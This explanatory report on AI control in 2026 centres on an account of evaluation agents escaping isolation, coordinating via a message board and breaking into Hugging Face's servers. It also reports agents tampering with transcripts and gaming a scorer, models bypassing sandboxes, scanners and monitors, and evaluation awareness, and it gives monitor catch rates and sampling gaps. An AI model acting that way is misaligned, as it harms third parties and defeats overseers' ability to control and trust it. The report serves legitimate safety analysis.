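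Critics see self-interest in the proposals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the regulators trustworthy.

The companies can reply that no one should expect them to slow down alone. Someone can support a higher tax without volunteering to pay more than everyone else, and the letter's signatories say that competition discourages each company from slowing by itself. This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it also makes their support for pacing weak evidence that they would accept a law that made them lose their lead.

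### Where the next dollar should go

Dung and Mai advise favouring techniques that fail in different conditions. Someone with money for only one more layer can use this as a rule for choosing it, whereas the advice to "use several layers" is little help. If a company's monitor misses 10% of attempts, adding a restriction that independently fails 40% of the time would let only 4% past both. A second monitor that also misses 10% would add nothing if it missed the same attempts.

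The ranking this rule produces will differ between companies. A company with three similar monitors and no limits on its agents' permissions should probably spend its next dollar on adding those limits. One with strict permissions but nobody reading its logs should start by having someone read them. To apply the rule well, a company has to test its safeguards in combination, as Bowman proposes for audits, to learn which attempts would get past all of them.

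## The 2026 Hugging Face attack as a test of both

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment, and OpenAI's monitoring missed them while they broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have since published detailed accounts, which show fairly well where detection and intervention each failed.

### From a missing file to an attack

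The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

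The agents began communicating two months earlier, during training. OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on a shared internal service asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both the messaging and the internet access around that time.

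On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service by overloading it. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board.

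OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (all times here are UTC), and by the evening of 8 July they had a new message board. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them with the other agents.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. At 04:38 agents got one of its servers to return secret data, and at 16:07 they ran their first command there. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several of its computing clusters. They then copied private data and source code. Hugging Face later cut off network access, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Agents next turned to OpenAI's own research computers, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a whole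 cluster.

### Who noticed what, and when

On 19 July, OpenAI's security team discovered unusual activity on OpenAI's own computers, but nobody there yet connected it with Hugging Face. Two early accounts that seem to contradict each other can therefore both be true. OpenAI's first statement, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* summarises, credited the team with discovering the models' unusual activity. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and called the FBI.

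Hugging Face had found the intrusion by itself. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, credits AI software that sorts through the company's security data, and says the company doesn't know whose model was behind the attack. Hugging Face's detection was slow too. noze reports that several of its security systems produced signals during the attack, but nobody rated them as serious enough or put them together in time. About 58 hours passed between the first leak of secret data and the agents' last action.

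Sources also disagree about when the two companies first spoke. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI staff, gives 16 July. OpenAI gives 17 July, and Reuters gives about 20 July. In the earlier contact, OpenAI was only asking, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials that its internal investigation had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to learn what its agents had done, and needed Hugging Face's help to work it out.

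### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Some gave out assignments, and some persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the group.

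Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to get the answers. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have passed with the answers they already had.

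Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and joined anyway. Of 533 agents already using the board when the attack started, more than 90% took part. A few refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the hacking "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another stopped because it had no permission to attack an outside company, then resumed after a fellow agent posted "GO".

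Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. These were small tests, and the agents' reasoning showed that they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. But investigators read the same transcripts, and more extensive tampering might have been harder to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but this doesn't rule out attempts it missed.

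The inquiry was limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's computers, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their text, although they say they noted any important removals. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators.

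The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of it to AI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that one of the AI systems they used had taken part in the hack. They don't think it deceived them but can't confirm that. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The counts of agents and messages are probably sound because they come largely from a direct copy of the message board. Figures that depend on an AI's judgment of what an agent was trying to do are less certain. For example, one search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser criteria gave about 50%.

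### Monitors that were switched off, and warnings that people saw

OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been at least 35 hours before the agents ran their first command on its servers. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began stopping tests five and a half hours after an alert. At that speed, a day's warning would have left plenty of time to stop the tests before the break-in.

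This estimate is favourable to the monitors. Before checking what they would have caught, OpenAI had used hindsight to make them better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. The agents were also unusually easy to monitor, since they discussed their plans openly and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that they wanted to disguise their reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the estimate. Still, monitors wouldn't have needed to be very sensitive to notice hundreds of agents writing about breaking into another company. Switching on an existing system is probably among the easiest improvements a developer can make.

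An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the events of 27 June give reason to doubt that anyone would have. Responders had identified both the message board and the test producing it, but they let the test continue. In the terms of the earlier formula, response failed that day even though detection had worked. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage still didn't know the board existed, although one of the company's teams had seen activity on it in May and its responders had seen it in June.

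Better monitoring alone might not have changed those decisions. The staff had no agreed rule that communication between isolated agents is serious enough to stop a test. Such a rule takes little effort to write, and it would have let staff act on the evidence they already had. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and has since set rules for when staff must pause a run.

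Hugging Face also had signals before anyone understood them. Both companies were weakest between when a sign appeared and when someone decided to act, so neither a more sensitive detector nor a faster off switch would have directly addressed the problem.

### The isolation and the clean-up

Isolation is a restriction that always applies, so it should have worked without anyone suspecting the agents. It failed despite OpenAI's testing because the agents found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concludes that blocking direct internet access wasn't enough and that it needs several independent barriers to contain any single failure.

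OpenAI had also weakened several safeguards at once. It ran the models without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, the second model that reviews risky actions for customers, and the instructions that tell its products to stay within bounds. Each omission makes some sense in a test of ability. But as a result, the models most likely to break out had the fewest other safeguards, and containing them depended entirely on the isolation. Carlucci and colleagues warned about this kind of correlated failure.

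The clean-up of 5 July shows how hard it is to keep a system stopped. Responders closed the routes they knew of, but agents found others within three days. The research model had done part of its training while the first message board was available, so wiping the board didn't remove what the model had learned from using it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests without having corrected the behaviour.

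### What stopped the agents

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face. A large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. The attack might have gone much further if the runs that ended on 12 July had continued, so its end is poor evidence that anyone's safeguards worked.

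OpenAI's own response began with the alert of 19 July:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about activity on OpenAI's research systems |
| 14:43 | Agents have access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to that security tool |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a machine outside their test environment |
| 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
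| 20 July | Staff block new runs, cut off outgoing network access and contact Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down the research model's whole family and locked down its weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version from the same family |

The agents did a good deal of their damage to OpenAI between the alert and the first halt. Five and a half hours from alert to halt may be fast enough for a person investigating carefully, but these agents took less than four hours to go from the activity that triggered the alert to full control of a machine. By 14:43 they also held credentials for the tool that had detected them. OpenAI doesn't say they used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but a longer delay would have given them more opportunity to do so.

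The ten days between the alert and the last shutdown are less alarming than they look because staff cut off network access on the second day. But the version that was found on 29 July means OpenAI didn't have a complete list of where its most dangerous model was running.

Some of the agents active on 19 July came from a different unreleased model. They regained administrator access by reusing material that agents in the earlier attack had left behind. Shutting down only the model that led the attack on Hugging Face would therefore not have been enough.

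### Three explanations

People who blame poor detection point out that OpenAI could have stopped its agents if it had been watching them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's monitoring as inadequate. Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on a judgement of the model's intent made at the start of the test. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), he argues that new risks can arise during a long task, so a developer should reassess the model whenever it gains new abilities. The events support this, because agents that began by asking for a missing file were attacking another company two months later.

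Others consider it an ordinary failure of containment. The security researcher Gary McGraw calls the test environment "very badly engineered" in an interview quoted by The Indian Express (2026), and objects to describing models as though they escape or lie. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident", and that talk of rogue machines excuses the company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise finds mostly old lessons about isolating code and protecting credentials. At Hugging Face, a configuration error had given one account far too much access, which opened several clusters to the agents at once.

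This explanation has considerable merit, because OpenAI had noticed a serious break-in to the shared service on 5 July and was running dangerous tests again two days later. But "perfectly prevented" is too strong for an attack that relied on several flaws nobody had known about. Poor engineering also doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, sees the motive as the main problem. Cotra told Axios that only securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motives they will look for whatever holes remain. Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then try to replace the surveillance footage. OpenAI also concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. It reviewed the research model's training and found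 that the model had tried to probe systems outside the task more often as training went on, and had sometimes earned a reward for it, so the behaviour was not just a reaction to one strange test.

The test did bring out the behaviour strongly, though. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also took part more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when the models had the instructions and software that its customers' versions use. If that result holds up, simple instructions can suppress much of the behaviour in present models, but the underlying tendency may remain. A hundredfold reduction may also still leave many attempts when a company runs tens of thousands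 of agents.

In a personal assessment, Cotra went further and judged that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra expects that agents will probably be able to keep a hidden copy running inside an AI company within about six months, and that the copy could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to find it. The increase in scale and cooperation is well documented, but the remaining distance to a takeover is much harder to measure, especially because these agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden from human investigators if they had focused on them, and doubts that the next case will give such a clear warning.

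The three explanations are compatible. Working monitors with a firm rule for stopping would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and so would stronger isolation or models without a motive to cheat, so showing that one of these was missing doesn't show that it should get the next dollar of funding. Cotra's argument does bear on that choice, because it implies that any fixed restriction will protect less as models improve. Detection would still be necessary, because developers who try to train the motive away need a way to find out whether they have succeeded.

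### How much one incident can prove

The attack is a single case, but it is enough to show that agents at the level of mid-2026 can organise themselves in the hundreds without being told to, and can defeat isolation that a leading company had tested. It also shows that people can see clear signs of this and let it continue.

The attack can't show how often such incidents happen. To estimate d, the chance of detecting an attempt, or r, the chance of then stopping it, researchers would need to know how many similar attempts monitors had caught and staff had halted. Such successes seldom make the news, so the public record makes safeguards look worse than they are. It also omits attempts that nobody noticed, which makes safeguards look better. The incident also doesn't test detection against a model that conceals its reasoning from people, or a shutdown against one that resists it.

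Companies also influence which cases become public. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible, so OpenAI never had the chance to keep it secret. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents targeted a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to say nothing. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone but did not say when it learned of the incident.

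## Does detection get harder as models become more capable?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI would probably have caught them early if its monitors had been running. Later models may be harder to catch because they recognise tests more often and are better at keeping a plan out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to. But monitors are improving too, and companies missed much of the misbehaviour of 2026 largely because nobody was looking at the right logs.

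### Failures that tests did not bring out

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company let some of its staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model soon misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed.

One task was a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and posted on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. A half-hour test would have recorded good behaviour. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

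In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked its first attempt, so it bypassed the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the result.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. Models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI also found that its models tended to forget instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember helped. So part of the problem was that the old tests were too short and too unlike real work, which a company can fix by spending more on them. But OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

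Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic didn't know how much risk the model posed when it first gave staff access. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the most worrying behaviour in the early pilot appeared when staff used the model for complicated work, not in the company's evaluations. Both companies learned a great deal by letting a limited group use a model under supervision, so in these cases restricting access improved detection.

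### Models that recognise a test

The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at high reasoning effort and found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more such signs, according to Mowshowitz's account of the system card OpenAI published in November.

This makes good test results harder to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

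A simple calculation shows how far evaluation awareness could explain the improvement. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of the cases that it takes to be real, and never in those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share e of the tests, researchers will observe misbehaviour in

(1 − e)q

of them. With q at 48% and e at 41.1%, they would still see it in about 28% of tests. To bring the figure below 1%, the model would have to recognise about 98% of them. So either GPT-6 Astra really does behave better, or it recognises nearly every test of this kind and usually doesn't mention it. Apollo Research used different tests, so its figure is only a rough guide to e. Six days after publishing OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

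A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting its remarks about being tested can't settle whether it recognises tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both a model's tendency to distinguish tests from real use and its ability to do so. The study, done at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), puts models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company and checks whether they sabotage safety research.

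Anthropic relies mainly on watching how staff use a model in real work. It also uses "realism steering", which alters a model's internal activity to make the model more likely to treat a test as real. The results gave some evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't hiding bad behaviour during tests, but Anthropic has no direct evidence that the technique would reliably expose a model that was hiding it. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that evaluation awareness does the most damage when a model is dangerously misaligned. That seems right, since such a model has the strongest reason to behave well while people are watching. An average over mostly harmless models would therefore understate the problem.

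A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Claude broke into real computer systems in three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Claude had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the machines online. After a separate incident at AISI involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic tested newer models in a simulation of that scenario. They took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates Anthropic calls concerning. New models therefore seem to behave better on tests modelled on past incidents, but such tests are also becoming harder to trust.

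### Searching for planted faults

Researchers can measure an audit more directly by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. Anthropic's first major trial of this kind, the one Bowman cites, took place in 2025 and used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. Anthropic has since run several more:

| Models with planted faults | Result |
|---|---|
| One Claude 3.5 Haiku model with a well-hidden objective | Human investigators found it and traced its cause |
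| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ten odd behaviours, set by instructions | An automated auditor found seven |
| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models with subtle misalignment | The auditor rated all four worse than normal versions |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to undermine Anthropic | A person and an automated auditor found all three |
| One model that put flaws into code only in conditions the audit did not reproduce | The audit missed it |

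The third exercise also found worrying behaviour, to a lesser degree, in the normal versions. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth, which included two harmless models that the auditors correctly cleared. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. The 2025 study is the only major exercise in which Anthropic put great effort into hiding the fault, and its model was far less capable than those of 2026. These successes therefore provide little evidence about whether auditors would catch a very capable model that tries to hide its misalignment.

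The audit in the last exercise missed the planted fault, but Anthropic's monitoring of models at work detected the bad code, and its checks on training data detected the data used to plant the fault. This supports Dung and Mai's advice to combine methods that fail in different conditions. The auditors could examine the model only in situations they thought to create, whereas monitoring covers the situations that arise in use.

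Interpretability contributed to the 2025 study, but according to Anthropic, so did prompts that took the model out of its assistant role. The study therefore can't show how well interpretability would have worked alone.

More recent techniques try to make models explain themselves. In December 2025, Anthropic described activation oracles, models trained to answer questions in plain language about a model's internal activity. In April 2026 it introduced introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it picked up during fine-tuning. One adapter also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways from those used to build it. This is among the most encouraging results of 2026 for reading a model's intentions, because a tool that worked only on the models used to build it would be of little use on a new one. But researchers had planted the behaviours in these experiments,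 so they knew what a correct report would be. A model that developed a hidden aim by accident might represent it differently, and researchers would have no known answer to check its report against.

### Plans that a model has to write down

A model's chain of thought can reveal its intentions without any special tools. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations called this "A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" in the subtitle of a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why the opportunity exists and why it is fragile. A model can solve a sufficiently difficult task only by writing out steps, which a monitor can read. But a developer could lose this opportunity by changing how it rewards models in training, or by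 building models that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

An error in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results, gave the reward software access to the model's chain of thought. Such access can teach a model to write reasoning that earns a good score, even if that reasoning doesn't reflect what it intends. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether it changed how the models reason.

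OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. When instructed to, the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning, though OpenAI says this may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also says that it found no secret messages in ordinary-looking text and that the model broke fewer safety and security rules overall than its predecessor. These findings are better evidence that the model can evade monitoring than that it is inclined to. Still, Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's first author, has publicly expressed deep concern about the decline, Forkast reports.

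Anthropic measures the same ability with SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task and a secret one, and checks whether a monitor detects the second. In runs with long chains of thought, earlier models almost never finished the secret task undetected, but Mythos Preview did in about 3.8% of them. VentureBeat reports that the older Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often, in 18% of runs with extended thinking (a setting that lets it reason at length before answering). Both reports could be right if Opus 4.6 succeeded mostly in runs where it wrote little.

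VentureBeat takes the 18% as a warning, while Anthropic uses the same figure to argue that a model with hidden goals would almost certainly be caught. Both have a point. A model has an 18% chance of escaping notice once, but only about a one in 5,000 chance of doing so five times in a row, if the attempts are independent. The monitor therefore protects much better against a long campaign of sabotage than against a single act.

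Detection also depends on how much a model can work out without writing anything down. Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that, without a chain of thought, Opus 4.6 could solve about half of the maths problems that take a person 2.4 minutes. The figure for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was about the same, so this ability hadn't grown noticeably. A complicated theft of model weights would take much more thought than that, and the model would probably have to write some of it down. But a model that wanted to slow down safety research could do the work a little badly, which takes hardly any planning. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors might then have nothing to find.

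Some employees of AI companies expect the problem to get much worse. One researcher told Axios in November 2026 that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. This is a prediction about future models, whereas the published tests mostly show current models hiding things when researchers ask them to.

### What a catch rate measures

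Published figures for how much monitors catch range from nearly everything to nearly nothing. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. It also reports that, in a test of 40 specially designed attacks, the monitoring missed 20 in all ten tries and caught only eight every time.

The two 50% figures probably describe the same result, since a monitor that never catches 20 of 40 attacks catches the other 20 at least once. It caught eight of those 20 every time and the other 12 between one and nine times out of ten, so a single try caught between 23% and 47% of all 40 attacks on average. Running the monitor again would help only with those 12.

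These figures don't mean that the monitor misses half of all misbehaviour. Anthropic's own appendix on monitoring Opus 4.6 doesn't contain the 50% figure. It reports that the monitor caught 91% of 187 subtle simulated attacks, 100% of 37 simpler ones, 98% of 46 from another source, and all five that people made by editing real transcripts. Axios's 40 attacks were presumably much harder. They may come from SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection that Anthropic published in May 2026 to expose the blind spots of leading monitors, though Axios doesn't name the test.

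Anthropic's April report allows a fairer comparison because it gives results for an older and a newer monitor on the same tests. The newer monitor writes out its reasoning before it decides.

| Test | Older monitor | Newer monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated transcripts of dangerous behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Secret tasks that Mythos Preview completed | 70% | 93% |
| Attack strategies that took a human tester moderate effort | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
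| The human tester's best strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| A set of 20 hard attacks | 90% | 87% |
| The same attacks in much longer transcripts | 68% | 63% |
| Ordinary internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

The newer monitor did better on most tests, but it also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more readily. Both monitors did worse on long transcripts, which is a bad sign because agents are working for longer and longer. Neither monitor could stop the best strategy that the METR tester found in three weeks.

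Anthropic admits that its monitoring relies significantly on attackers not knowing its weaknesses. When asked to guess these weaknesses, Mythos Preview didn't name the most important ones. In a separate test of the monitor that watches training, the model rewrote transcripts of its own cheating to make them look less suspicious. It got none of them below the threshold for a severe warning in one attempt, but succeeded with about 40% when given up to ten rounds of feedback from the monitor. A more capable model might need less feedback, so this kind of protection could weaken quickly.

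Even when a monitor flags an attack, researchers may not see it. At Anthropic, a second filter first discards 95% of flags. In one test, staff hid five attack transcripts in a day's traffic, and four got through to the researchers. If that rate held generally, a monitor that flagged 87% of attacks would bring about 70% of them to anyone's attention. The monitor flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the filter didn't pass on either one. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish enough for outsiders to judge how well their monitoring works.

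### Better models as monitors

A more capable model may be harder to catch, but it may also make a better monitor. A fair test has to hold every monitor to the same false-alarm rate, since any monitor can catch more attacks by flagging more runs. *Monitoring benchmark/Semi-automated red-teaming for AI control* sets this rate at about 1% of honest runs. It grades its attacks by difficulty and aims to identify which abilities matter most in a monitor, such as noticing a harmful action or resisting persuasion.

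OpenAI's replay test in July showed that its new safeguards were an improvement, but OpenAI published no figures, and the model didn't always attempt the same misaligned action when OpenAI replayed a case. The actions that the safeguards missed were also of low severity partly because of luck. In one case the model ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and only a time limit prevented the shutdown.

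A stronger monitor is useful only if it reports honestly what it sees. Anthropic ran a few small tests of whether a Claude model would overlook another's bad behaviour, and saw nothing worrying. Those tests were probably not very realistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of leading models from several developers, and the behaviour they described included falsifying the labels used for AI monitoring. A developer may therefore prefer to use an older model that it trusts more as a monitor. In its August risk report, Anthropic still listed Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 as its monitors, although they were monitoring more capable models. Any benefit from more capable monitors then arrives a generation late, and a large jump in capability would widen the gap between the monitor and the model it monitors.

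### Misbehaviour that nobody was watching

Even an excellent monitor catches nothing in traffic it doesn't check. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that one monitor of Anthropic's internal traffic checks 25% of the important actions of common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other traffic that involves tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all happened in the traffic that it sampled at 0.2%.

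If a monitor reads 0.2% of traffic and recognises 90% of the harmful actions it reads, it will catch any given harmful action only 0.18% of the time. Perfect recognition would raise this to 0.2%, whereas reading 25% of the traffic would raise it to 22.5%. Long sessions give the monitor more chances. With 0.2% sampling, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one of an agent's 100 actions, while 25% sampling gives it a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten.

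Anthropic has found several problems only by accident or long afterwards:

- An employee outside the monitoring system gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. It started further agents without the usual permission checks, and one deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone, and it has no monitoring record to confirm its belief that the deletion was a mistake.
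- The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.
- In July, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".
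- For eleven months, the filters that block dangerous biology questions were off for about 50,000 contractors. The setting that turned them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged.

None of these delays shows that the models had become too capable to catch. The same gaps in monitoring would have hidden a much weaker model, and Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in the cyber incidents the company studied. Money and staff can close most of these gaps, and Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was extending its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. For a company with gaps like these, reading more of its logs is probably a better use of additional money than inventing a better monitor.

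But closing the gaps takes a lot of searching. Mowshowitz notes that the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that three of those runs, about one in 47,000, led to break-ins. A later review covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. People can't read that many, and Anthropic's researchers review only about 50 cases a week, so AI monitors with known blind spots do nearly all the work. A company also has to know that a gap exists before it can close it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic wrote that the eleven-month failure made it think other, similar problems were more likely.

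## Can a dangerous model be stopped once it is noticed?

A company that spots a dangerous model in its logs still has to halt it before it does harm. In July 2026, OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to make the first halt. It has since given its staff deadlines and built a switch that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. But the switch works only on OpenAI's own computers, and developers have no such switch for copies of their models that run elsewhere.

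### From an alarm to a halt at OpenAI

The deadlines come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which appeared on 18 August. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the detectors as they stood at the end of October, and OpenAI announced the switch, called Control Room, on 9 November. Together they work like this:

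1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they pass to the next step.
2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate a test.
3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent pieces together what happened. It can read earlier transcripts, check what a test was for and run its own code in isolation.
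4. The system alerts staff. OpenAI aims to do this within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Those teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
6. Control Room withdraws the job's authorisation, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds.

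Training runs for the most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the classifiers and go straight to the AI reviewer.

Step 5 makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. On 27 June, responders found isolated agents using a shared message board and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alarm was false before continuing, which would have been hard because the message board was real.

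The August rules apply when a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all tool use by the more capable Astra models because it thought they might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

### How Control Room works

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output. Each job gets an identification number when it starts and includes that number in every request for output. The request goes to an inference engine (the chips and software that run the model), which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a researcher or a monitoring system marks its number as terminated in Control Room, and the engines then reject its requests.

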